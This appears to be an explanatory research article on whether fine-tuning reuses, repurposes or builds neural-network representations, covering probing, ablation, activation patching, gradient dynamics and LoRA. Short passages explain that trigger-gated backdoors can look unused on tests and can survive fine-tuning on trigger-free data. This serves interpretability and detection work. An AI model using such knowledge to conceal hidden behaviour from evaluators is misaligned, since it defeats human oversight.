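# Does fine-tuning repurpose representations the pretrained model carried but never used?

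## What it means for a representation to be present but unused

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been through a long, general stage called pretraining. A large language model is pretrained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning then turns it into something more specific, such as an assistant that answers questions, a coding agent, or a system that reasons at length before it replies. Fine-tuning usually takes far less data than pretraining, yet it can change behaviour a great deal. One explanation is that the pretrained network already contains much of what fine-tuning seems to teach. The network encodes more about its input than its outputs reveal, and fine-tuning may only need to connect some of that information to the output (recruitment). Fine-tuning might instead redirect internal structure that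 already did another job (repurposing) or build new structure (new construction).

The difference matters in practice because, if fine-tuning mostly recruits existing representations, inspecting a model's internals might give some warning of behaviour that further training could bring out. But the recruitment account assumes that those representations were unused, and "unused" is hard to define.

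### Activations, directions and the kinds of fine-tuning

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and hold a list of numbers, called activations, for each one. The activations pass through a stack of layers, each with attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at a single token. Each component adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and later components take their input from that sum. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token. Each MLP expands them to 3,072 and then projects them back to 768.

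A direction is a vector in such a space. How far an activation extends along it can encode a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A property that the network encodes this way is a feature. Several directions together span a subspace. A direction's readout is the set of later weights that turn its value into an effect on the output.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. One method, supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token prediction on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces how many numbers are trained. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer applies W + BA instead of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The update BA reads from 16 directions, given by the rows of A, and writes to 16 directions,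 given by the columns of B.

Other methods differ in where the training signal comes from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same sort of comparisons without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to compute the reward, for example by checking a sum or running a test. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. In all these cases, "base model" means the model just before the fine-tuning being discussed, even if it has already had some instruction training.

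### A network with three units

Take a network that receives a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, x, 0), and outputs their weighted sum with readout weights w = (1, 0, 1). For x = 1 the hidden values are (1, 1, 0) and the output is 1.

Setting unit 1 to zero drops the output from 1 to 0. Changing unit 2 to 0, 5, or 500 leaves the output at 1 because the weight on that unit is zero. Unit 3 is already at zero, so removing it does nothing, but raising it to 2 increases the output to 3.

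Units 2 and 3 are both output-inert, meaning that removing either one leaves the output unchanged on the inputs tested. Unit 2 is causally disconnected because nothing downstream uses its value, even though that value accurately tracks the input. Unit 3 is dormant because nothing activates it, although it has a working readout. Training must therefore change the weights after unit 2 to put it to use, but the weights before unit 3.

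Unit 1 is already in use, so fine-tuning can use it for a new behaviour only alongside its current job or at that job's expense. A property that none of the three values reflects is absent.

| State before fine-tuning | Toy network | Probe | Removal | Raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causally disconnected | Unit 2 | Finds the property | No change | No change |
| Dormant | Unit 3 | Finds nothing on these inputs | No change | Output changes |
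| Used for another purpose | Unit 1 | Finds its present property | Output changes | Output changes |
| Absent | None | Finds nothing | Nothing to remove | Nothing to raise |

The last three columns show the standard tests. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to decode a property. It shows whether the property is present, and it recovers x from unit 2 as easily as from unit 1. Ablation removes a direction to see what behaviour goes missing, which shows whether the model uses that direction on the tested inputs. Steering adds to a direction while the model runs to see what behaviour appears, which shows what effect the direction could have. Each test can mislead in real networks, and interpreting the later evidence depends largely on knowing the literature on how.

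### Decodable but not used

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every main verb in the data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still read tense from the resulting sentence vectors with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes did about as well on networks trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data.

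Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When they started with random vectors instead (on the full dataset), accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63%. This is a small example of the premise of recruitment, that earlier training leaves behind information the later task doesn't require. The experiment shows that the networks didn't need the tense information, but not that they didn't use it, because nobody tested them with it removed.

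In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) added a removal step to probing. They worked with BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in masked words. Their procedure fits a linear probe for a property, projects the directions that probe uses out of the activations, and repeats with a fresh probe until no linear probe beats guessing the most common answer. BERT's final layer then predicts words from the modified activations.

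Probes could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Erasing that information meant removing 36 directions from BERT's representations, but its word prediction accuracy did not fall (94.0% before, 94.2% after). The results were similar for the ends of phrases. In contrast, erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions only cut it to 89.7%. The method can therefore detect when BERT uses information, so the null result for phrase boundaries is meaningful evidence that BERT did not use them to predict words.

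That null result comes from runs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. In the same paper's runs with the word masked, as in BERT's pretraining, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. The drop was larger when the erasure happened in the middle layers. The null result therefore supports only the claim that BERT's last step does not use phrase boundaries when the word is visible.

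Larger and newer models also show gaps of this kind, though there the gaps look more like a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Google's instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when it was told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They took an established probe for truth and split its direction into the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Only two of the 16 features that aligned best with the probe were also among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

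Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe had found a mixture of features, some that drove the answer and others that had little effect on it. Even the weaker features changed some answers, so anyone looking for unused directions in a model of this size should expect many such in-between cases.

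### When removal and steering give the wrong answer

Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and uses only the second copy. A probe may read y from the first copy. If an experimenter then deletes the first copy, the network's behavior doesn't change, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the network doesn't use y. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives this example and reports finding the pattern in practice.

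Jiang trained small four-layer networks of several designs on tasks such as parity, which means tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. On parity and a related task, deleting the single direction a probe had found lowered the networks' accuracy by between 0 and 4.9%. The representation may still have been in use despite this small loss, because a new probe, fitted after the deletion, read the answer as well as before. When Jiang deleted directions one after another, as in amnesic probing, the networks lost 78 to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten settings, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed under 4%.

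If deleting one direction doesn't change the network's performance, that is therefore very weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property, because the result only concerns that direction. Even full linear erasure can't rule out that the network uses the property, since a network can encode it in a form that no linear probe detects. In one of Jiang's runs, parity became undecodable after 23 deletions, and the network still solved the task perfectly well.

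Steering can also give false negatives. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored SAE features of two Gemma-2 models on how well each feature tracks particular words in the input and how far amplifying it pushes related words into the output. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", but moderate amplification had no visible effect on the output's topic. Strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 tracked nothing recognisable in the input, but amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

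Later layers evidently read the "primary" feature as information about the preceding word, so it should not be classed as unused. The steering test checked only whether the model produced text about the concept, and its negative result does not rule out other effects.

### An effect the model does not normally produce

The opposite error is more troublesome for the question of recruitment, because it can make an idle direction look like a working part. It arises in activation patching, a technique in which a researcher runs the model on one input, saves an activation, and inserts it into a run on another input. Subspace patching inserts only the part along a chosen direction. Let a be the activation on the source input, b the activation on the target input, and v a direction of length one. The patched activation is

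b′ = b + (v·a − v·b) v.

If the output now behaves as though the model had received the source input, it is tempting to conclude that v is where the model keeps the difference between the two. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed why this can fail. Let u be a causally disconnected direction whose value differs between the inputs, and let d be a dormant direction at right angles to it, whose value is about the same on both. Patch along their sum, scaled to length one:

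v = (u + d)/√2.

The difference v·a − v·b then comes entirely from u. But the patch writes that difference along v, and half of v is d, which has a readout. With W for the weights that come next, so that Wu = 0, the result is

Wb′ = Wb + ½ (u·a − u·b) Wd.

The last term arises only from the patch. Patching along u alone has no effect because nothing uses u, and patching along d alone has almost no effect because the value along d hardly differs between the inputs.

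The three-unit network is a numerical example of this. If we run it on x = 1 and patch from x = 5 along the sum of units 2 and 3, the hidden values become (1, 3, 2) and the output rises from 1 to 3. If the weight on unit 3 is 2, the network is the same as Makelov and colleagues' toy network with the units reordered, and the same patch raises the output to 5. Patching unit 1, which carries the signal, also gives 5.

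Their example from a real model uses unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop, and the sentence ends as John hands some milk to somebody. GPT-2 Small correctly supplies "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The model's choice depends partly on a signal about which of the two names came first. The researchers trained a direction inside the MLP of layer 8 so that patching along it would reverse this signal. They then measured what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

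Patching along the learned direction removed 46.7% of the preference, but only 13.5% once the disconnected part of the direction was taken out. Patching the entire MLP activation, which contains the direction, gave −8%, meaning the model became slightly more confident in the right answer. By contrast, patching along a direction trained in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, and 127.5% without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore.

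The reason for the contrast is structural. An MLP in GPT-2 Small projects 3,072 numbers down to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden layer are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the MLP's output for any input. In the residual stream after layer 8, Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that every later component ignores and found none. If that is typical, unused information in the residual stream is rarely disconnected in this strict sense. Some component usually reads it, but the result is too weak, cancels out, or matters only on other inputs.

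### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the label "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, the method that found the GPT-2 directions. They argued that even a faithful direction will usually have some component that the next weights map to zero, so a test that removes this component can lead researchers to reject faithful directions too. In the toy network, they took the unit that carries the signal, removed that component from its direction, and patched from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1. The output was 1.8 instead of 5.

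That number depends on how the direction is scaled. The calculation keeps what remains of the direction at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching along the subspace this remainder spans, which means restoring it to length one. The output is then 5, and the faithful unit passes. But the illusory direction passes too, because only one direction affects the readout in a network with a single output. The toy example therefore illustrates the mechanism but cannot settle whether the test is fair.

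Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also pointed out that the preference measure can change a lot without the answer changing. For example, a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a shift of roughly 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance that several components normally share such a signal, so one component shifting half of it is a large contribution. The choice of measure does not explain the central oddity, which is that patching part of the MLP moved the preference strongly and patching the whole MLP did not.

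Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give the most general treatment so far. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has an opposite effect. On the GPT-2 figures, that opposite effect would have to be about 55 points for the rest of the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had considered this explanation, that the layer holds two real signals that cancel, but thought it unlikely, partly because they could find such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

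Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to how researchers train the direction. Standard training rewards a bigger effect without limit, so it selects parts that overshoot. In one small model judging film reviews, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire input did. When they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of the input itself, the overshoot at that site largely disappeared across fourteen models. They recommend also patching the whole state, which takes little extra compute, and being suspicious of any part that has a larger effect than the whole.

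A patching effect that is spurious as an account of the current model may still show what a small change in weights could do. Makelov and colleagues show that for a patch along one direction in an MLP, there is an edit to the weights, of the form W + abᵀ for two vectors a and b, that has the same effect at the patched token. This edit is a rank-one LoRA update. So when a patch connects a disconnected direction to a dormant one, fine-tuning could make that connection permanent, even though the patch is not evidence of how the base model works. The result does not establish whether gradient descent would find this edit.

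### "Never used" is a claim about every input

Ablation and steering are both tested on a particular set of inputs, and a direction that has no effect on that set may matter on a larger one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. As a set of inputs grows, the collection of activation changes that leave the output the same for every input in the set can only shrink or stay the same. They call the changes that drop out "dormant behavioral changes", which are harmless in the contexts tested but consequential in others.

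Grant and colleagues construct a small example in which steering an activation from class B towards class A switches on a hidden unit that no natural input activates. The network outputs A as intended, unless a second quantity, which represents context, exceeds 0.75. The same intervention then makes the network output C, even though those context values would not produce C on their own. Finding every such case would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

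The obvious practical concern is backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained into a model to appear only under a particular condition, such as a certain phrase in the prompt. On any test set without that phrase, the directions that produce the behaviour may look as unused as unit 3.

Sometimes the weights alone show that a representation is unused. Unit 2 has a readout weight of zero, so no input can make it affect the output, and the ignored dimensions of an MLP's hidden layer are similarly guaranteed to have no effect. In nearly every other case, a claim that a representation is unused should specify the inputs, layer and outputs that the researcher measured. For example, if Elazar and colleagues had tested only visible words, BERT's representation of phrase boundaries would have seemed unused.

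### What each account predicts

If fine-tuning recruits a disconnected direction, a probe should find the property in the base model, but erasing the whole subspace that encodes it or steering along the direction should not change the base model's output over a broad range of inputs. After fine-tuning, the same erasure should destroy the new behaviour. The direction should stay roughly where it was, so that a probe fitted to the base model still works on the fine-tuned one, and the important weight changes should be downstream of it. If the direction was dormant instead, steering along it should already produce the behaviour in the base model, and fine-tuning should mainly change the weights that activate it.

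If fine-tuning repurposes a direction, erasing that direction from the base model should damage some other behaviour. After fine-tuning, erasing it should damage the new behaviour, and the old function should have weakened, changed or moved elsewhere. Repurposing is easy to mistake for recruitment. If a researcher's test inputs don't exercise the old function, the direction will appear inert in the base model, and the researcher will report that fine-tuning recruited it. Testing a wider set of inputs can later overturn that report. A finding of repurposing is much less likely to be corrected to recruitment, because damage demonstrated against proper controls still stands when more inputs are tested.

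If fine-tuning built the representation from scratch, probes for the property should fail throughout the base model, and the base model's activations should not vary with the property along the direction found in the fine-tuned model. Steering the base model along that direction should have no effect if the readout is also new. It may well have an effect if fine-tuning attached a new detector to an old readout, a mixed case that probably deserves its own name.

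Even when a probe finds a property in the base model, fine-tuning could build a second copy of it and leave the original unused, just as h = (y, y) holds the same value twice. To tell whether fine-tuning recruited the original or built a copy, a researcher has to find the property's subspace in the base model and erase it from the fine-tuned model at the same layer. The new behaviour should disappear if fine-tuning recruited the original, and survive if it built a copy elsewhere.

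## What gradient descent does to an unused direction

Erasing the right subspace can show whether fine-tuning reused an existing representation or built a copy of it, but not why. Much of the explanation is that gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how strongly a small change in that weight would reduce the error. For an unused direction, the size of these changes depends on whether the model lacks a readout for the direction or whatever would activate it.

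### The two gradients

The three-unit network computes y = w·h with h = Vx, where V holds the weights into the hidden units and w holds the readout weights. Let e be the error, meaning the target minus the output, and let the loss be ½e². One step of gradient descent with step size η then changes the weights by

Δw = η e h

ΔV = η e w x

Under gradient descent, a unit's readout weight changes in proportion to the unit's value, and the weight feeding the unit changes in proportion to the readout weight. A disconnected unit has a value but a readout weight of zero, so training recruits it by growing that weight. If the unit is instead dormant, with a nonzero readout weight but a value of zero, training recruits it by changing the weight that feeds it.

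Take x = 1, V = (1, 1, 0) and w = (1, 0, 1) as before, and suppose the target is 2 and the step size is 0.1. After one step, w = (1.1, 0.1, 1) and V = (1.1, 1, 0.1). The output rises from 1 to 1.21 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.41.

If training continues in very small steps, w + V grows by the same factor in every unit and w − V shrinks by that factor. We can calculate the final weights from this.

| Unit | State at the start | w, V at the start | w, V after one step | w, V when the output reaches 2 | Contribution to the output |
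|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In use | 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.244, 1.244 | 1 → 1.549 |
| 2 | Disconnected | 0, 1 | 0.1, 1 | 0.220, 1.024 | 0 → 0.226 |
| 3 | Dormant | 1, 0 | 1, 0.1 | 1.024, 0.220 | 0 → 0.226 |

Training brings unit 2 into use almost entirely by changing its readout, and the weight feeding it moves by only 2.4%. That fits the prediction that a recruited direction should stay roughly where it was. But unit 1, which was already in use, supplies 55% of the added output, because both of its weights start above zero and so both grow. The two formulas don't favour idle units. When a used feature and an unused one both help with the new task, training changes both, and ablating either afterwards will remove only part of the new behaviour.

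If a fourth unit had both weights at zero, they would never change. Changing either weight alone has no effect on the output, so both gradients are zero. Real weights are rarely exactly zero, but if both are tiny, each grows at a rate set by the other, and the unit takes a long time to have much effect on the output. Building a feature and its readout together from nothing is therefore slower than attaching a new readout to an existing feature, or a new detector to an existing readout.

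With many training examples, a unit's readout changes by the average of e times the unit's value. If the value is unrelated to the errors, the positive and negative contributions cancel and the readout stays near zero. So training recruits a feature the base model encodes only if that feature helps predict the base model's errors on the fine-tuning data. Among features that do, those that vary more get larger updates.

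The same calculation holds for any weight matrix W in a deep network. Let h be the input activation, and let g be the direction in which a small change to the matrix's output would reduce the loss fastest. With learning rate η, a gradient step on one example adds η g hᵀ to W. The edit that Makelov and colleagues described, which connects a disconnected direction u to a dormant one, has the same form. If u is disconnected, Wu is zero before the step and equals the average of η (u·h) g over the examples after it. Gradient descent therefore begins to build the connection whenever the value along u is correlated with g, but it also builds connections from every other part of h that is correlated with g.

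### Units that are off on every input

Unit 3 could recover because the toy network is linear. Many networks pass each hidden value through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. If a unit is off on every training input, its value is always zero, so its readout gets no gradient. The weights feeding the unit get no gradient either, however large the readout is, because their gradient is multiplied by the ReLU's slope, which is zero for negative inputs. The unit can become active again only on different inputs or after a change elsewhere in the network.

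Suppose a backdoor relies on a ReLU unit that turns on only when a trigger phrase is present. If the fine-tuning data never contain that phrase, the training loss gives that unit's weights zero gradient. Fine-tuning could still disable the backdoor, but only by changing layers that the backdoor shares with other behaviour.

The best-known study of such units is *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). It tracked dormant units, those whose average activation was at or near zero, in agents learning to play Atari games from rewards. The share of dormant units rose throughout training. Units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant, and deleting them did not affect the agents' scores.

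Sokar and colleagues also tested whether dormant units act as spare capacity for later training. They took an agent with many dormant units and trained it to imitate a stronger agent. It did worse than a freshly initialised network trained the same way, and the number of dormant units kept rising. They made the units usable again by giving them random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero. In the terms used here, this turns a dormant unit into a disconnected one, which leaves the output unchanged but gives the readout a gradient.

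Language models may not accumulate dead units the way these agents do, because the cause in the agents seems to be that their training targets keep changing. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on fixed labels, the share of dormant units fell, and when they kept reshuffling the labels, it rose. Pretraining on a fixed body of text looks more like the fixed-label case.

Low activation is also a poor guide to whether a unit can learn. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that it misidentifies units in networks with residual connections, normalisation layers or activation functions other than ReLU, all of which are common in transformers. In one such network, resetting the least active units destroyed many that still had large gradients. The paper instead scores each unit by the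 size of the loss gradient with respect to its output. In the toy network, this gradient is the error times the readout weight, so unit 2 would score zero even though its readout weight can grow. To find the units that training could recruit, a researcher would need to measure both activation and this gradient.

### What LoRA can learn first

LoRA's first steps depend on how its two added matrices, B and A, start out. In the original method, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, A starts with random numbers and B starts at zero, so that BA is zero and the model begins exactly as the base model. For a single example, the updates are

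ΔB = η g (Ah)ᵀ

ΔA = η (Bᵀg) hᵀ

When B is zero, the update to A is also zero, so LoRA's first step changes only B. That step learns what to add to the layer's output based on the input directions that the random rows of A pick out. Each row of A and its matching column of B form a new hidden unit that starts in the same state as unit 2, with a value but no readout.

In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, 16 random directions capture on average only 0.4% of the squared length of any given direction. If the base model encodes a useful but unused feature along one direction, A therefore picks up only a weak signal from it at first, mixed with many other features. Once B is nonzero, A also gets a gradient and can turn towards the feature. Finding out how far this happens in practice requires examining the weights of trained adapters.

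The directions LoRA writes to are less arbitrary than those it reads from. The first step makes each column of B a weighted average of the vectors g. Changing the layer's output along these vectors would change the loss, so they already have a readout. LoRA therefore starts by connecting random mixtures of existing features to existing readouts, and only later refines the mixtures.

Starting with A at zero and B random reverses the order. Each new unit then resembles unit 3, and LoRA first learns what to read while writing in random directions. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) found that starting with B at zero and A random works better on average. Its analysis suggests that this scheme tolerates larger learning rates before the outputs become unstable. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) reports that starting both matrices away from zero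 makes LoRA less sensitive to a badly chosen learning rate, especially one that is too small. Both matrices then get a gradient from the start. The random values also add some initial noise to the model's weights, which fine-tuning can correct if the values are a suitable size.

### Retraining only the output layer

If a researcher freezes every layer except the last, only the readout gradient remains. Fine-tuning then cannot create or change features, so any new ability has to come from features the network already had. The clearest evidence of this kind comes from image classifiers that rely on misleading cues.

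*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a classifier can label most of them correctly from the background. The researchers trained a network on these images, discarded its output layer, and fitted a new one on a small set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common.

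The method raised accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of class and misleading cue on which the network does worst. This accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9 to 88.3% on a dataset of celebrity photographs where hair colour is correlated with gender. It also rose on text, from 55.6 to 70.1% for a BERT model that classified comments as toxic or not. Average accuracy fell in all of these cases, from 98.1 to 94.2% on Waterbirds, because the misleading cue helps on most examples.

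These features were under-used, not unused. One network was trained only on images whose birds and backgrounds matched, and its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it reached 94% without retraining. It must already have had a working readout for the birds, which the background normally outweighed. They also found that the network's scores for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

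Another of their experiments comes closer to testing an unused feature. They stacked two pictures in each image, an easy digit on top and a harder picture below, and trained networks from scratch on data where the two halves always had the same label. On test images where the labels differed, the networks relied on the digit and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new output layer could still identify the lower half with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. In the first two cases, then, the trained networks contained a usable representation of the lower half that they had never needed.

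Later work narrows these conclusions. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But some units that the new output layer relied on respond to the lesion when there is no patch and mostly to the patch when there is one, so reweighting them strengthens both responses.

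The last layer may also lack a feature that earlier layers carry. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that fitting the new classifier to features from all layers improves accuracy on the worst-performing group. So if retraining the last layer fails, that is weak evidence that the network lacks the feature.

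*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* (ICLR 2025) reports that retraining the last layer improves performance on the worst group even when the new data have the same imbalance as the original training set. So balanced data exposing a neglected feature can't explain all of the gain. The paper's experiments did not support its initial explanation, which involved how tightly a network's features cluster by class.

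### When the features move too

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the features and the output layer together, which can damage good pretrained features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear networks with a single output.

The cause is that every update to V, given by ΔV = η e w x, lies along an input from the fine-tuning data. The features stay the same for input directions that never occur in those data, while the output layer adapts to the features that changed. Kumar and colleagues call this mismatch feature distortion.

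A network with one feature and two inputs is enough to show the effect. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has produced the right feature, with V = (1, 1). The fine-tuning data contain only the input (1, 0), with target 1, and the readout w starts at zero. Training increases w and V₁ while V₂ stays at 1. Because V₁² − w² keeps its starting value of 1, training stops at w = 0.786 and V₁ = 1.272. The network now answers (1, 0) correctly, but for (0, 1) it gives 0.786 instead of 1.

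A readout that starts at 2, as a random one might, does more damage. Training all the weights ends with w = 1.817, which is also the network's answer for (0, 1). Training only the readout would have brought the readout to 1 and made both answers correct. Fine-tuning all the weights from there would change nothing, since the error is already zero.

The theorem covers k features of inputs with d dimensions, squared loss and very small steps. It has four main assumptions:

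- The fine-tuning inputs span only m dimensions, with m smaller than d − k.
- The pretrained features are within a distance ε of the ideal ones, after the best rotation.
- The new test inputs vary in every direction.
- No direction that the pretrained features read lies entirely within the span of the fine-tuning inputs.

The error on the new inputs then satisfies, at every moment of training,

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖β★‖) / (1 + ‖β★‖)² − ε ]

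Here σ measures how much the new inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, and θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the fine-tuning data. The vector β★ is the correct map from inputs to answers. The term φ measures how far the starting output layer w₀ is from the ideal one w★, with φ² = |(w₀·w★)² − (w★·w★)²|.

The proof follows the small example. Outside the span of the fine-tuning data, the features never change, so the model can be right there only if w gets close to w★. But w starts far from w★, and the conserved quantity ties how far w moves to how far V moves. If w moves far enough, the features inside the span also change, which causes errors there. The model is wrong on some inputs throughout training, so stopping early does not help. Training the output layer first helps because it shrinks φ before the features can move.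 Kumar and colleagues proved that this removes the error entirely when the pretrained features are perfect, but had no comparable guarantee for imperfect features.

They then compared the methods on image classifiers, mostly ResNet-50, a convolutional network that was standard at the time. The average accuracies were:

| What they trained | Same kind of images as in fine-tuning | Different kind of images |
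|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the exceptions fit the theory well. When the new images closely resembled the fine-tuning images, as in one remake of a standard test set, training all the weights scored 92.3%, compared with 82.7% for training only the output layer. Training all the weights also did better when the pretrained features were worse.

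The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. In the linear theory, features stay fixed for input directions missing from the fine-tuning data, but here the features of unfamiliar images moved only slightly less than those of familiar ones. This does not refute the theory, because unfamiliar photographs share much of their structure with familiar ones. When the output layer was trained first, both movements shrank to about a seventeenth of their size or less, which supports the practical advice better than it supports the details of the mechanism.

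### Reusing a few pretrained features

Kumar and colleagues' theorem explains how fine-tuning can damage features, but not which features it will use when several would fit the data. Later theory studies that question with diagonal linear networks, which resemble the three-unit network except that each unit has its own input. The effect of input i on the output is a single coefficient βᵢ = wᵢVᵢ. When many sets of coefficients fit the training data, gradient descent settles on the one that minimizes a penalty, and pretraining changes that penalty.

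*Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) derives the penalty for networks whose readouts are reset after pretraining. If they are reset to zero, every pretrained feature starts fine-tuning in the state of unit 2, so this is in effect a theory of how training recruits disconnected features. Let p be a feature's coefficient after pretraining and β its coefficient after fine-tuning. If p is large compared with β, the penalty is roughly β²/|p|, which favours using many strong pretrained features. If p is very small, the penalty is roughly proportional to |β|, which favours using only a few new features.

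Lippl and Lindsey use the term nested feature selection for the range between these extremes, where fine-tuning favors pretrained features and uses only a few of them. Diagonal networks reach this range when the pretrained coefficients are moderately smaller than the new task requires, for example after the researcher shrinks all the weights. ReLU networks can reach it without this step. Fine-tuning can also rotate features slightly in ReLU networks, so it benefits from pretrained features that only resemble the ones it needs. This rotation is a modest form of repurposing, and a test that checks only for identical directions before and after fine-tuning would miss it.

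Lippl and Lindsey looked for the same pattern in image classifiers pretrained on 98 categories and fine-tuned on two others. They expected fine-tuning to leave the representation with fewer dimensions, nearly all of them inherited from pretraining. A convolutional network showed this pattern only after they shrank its weights, which also improved its accuracy. A vision transformer showed it without that change, and shrinking its weights made it less accurate.

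Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extended the analysis to a wide range of starting weights. They found four regimes:

- Fine-tuning reuses pretrained features with little change.
- It ignores them and learns a few new ones.
- It ignores them and spreads the work over many features.
- It reuses a few pretrained features and refines them.

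A network cannot rely fully on pretraining and also have the strongest preference for few features, so the last regime is always a compromise between the two. The regime depends partly on how large the early layers' weights are relative to the later ones before pretraining. Two networks could therefore learn the same pretraining task equally well, receive the same fine-tuning data, and still differ in whether they reuse old features or learn new ones.

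Anguita and colleagues found that shrinking the output layer before fine-tuning made their convolutional networks more accurate on new examples of the fine-tuning task, for intermediate amounts of data. Under Kumar and colleagues' distortion theorem, a readout near zero is a poor start. The theorem concerns inputs unlike those in the fine-tuning data, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Both of these theories reset the network so that its output is zero when fine-tuning begins. In Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, the pretrained network keeps its output, so the inherited features are already in use. In the limit they study, where the two weights of each unit start out nearly equal in size, the main part of the penalty depends only on the sign of each pretrained coefficient:

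| Feature | Penalty for a new coefficient β |
|---|---|
| Absent from the pretrained network's output | \|β\| |
| In use, and the new task needs the same sign | 0 |
| In use, and the new task needs the opposite sign | 2\|β\| |

In this model, a used feature can keep its old role without further training. Reversing that role takes twice as long as building a new feature to replace it, because the feature's coefficient has to pass through zero, where both of its weights are tiny and growth is slow.

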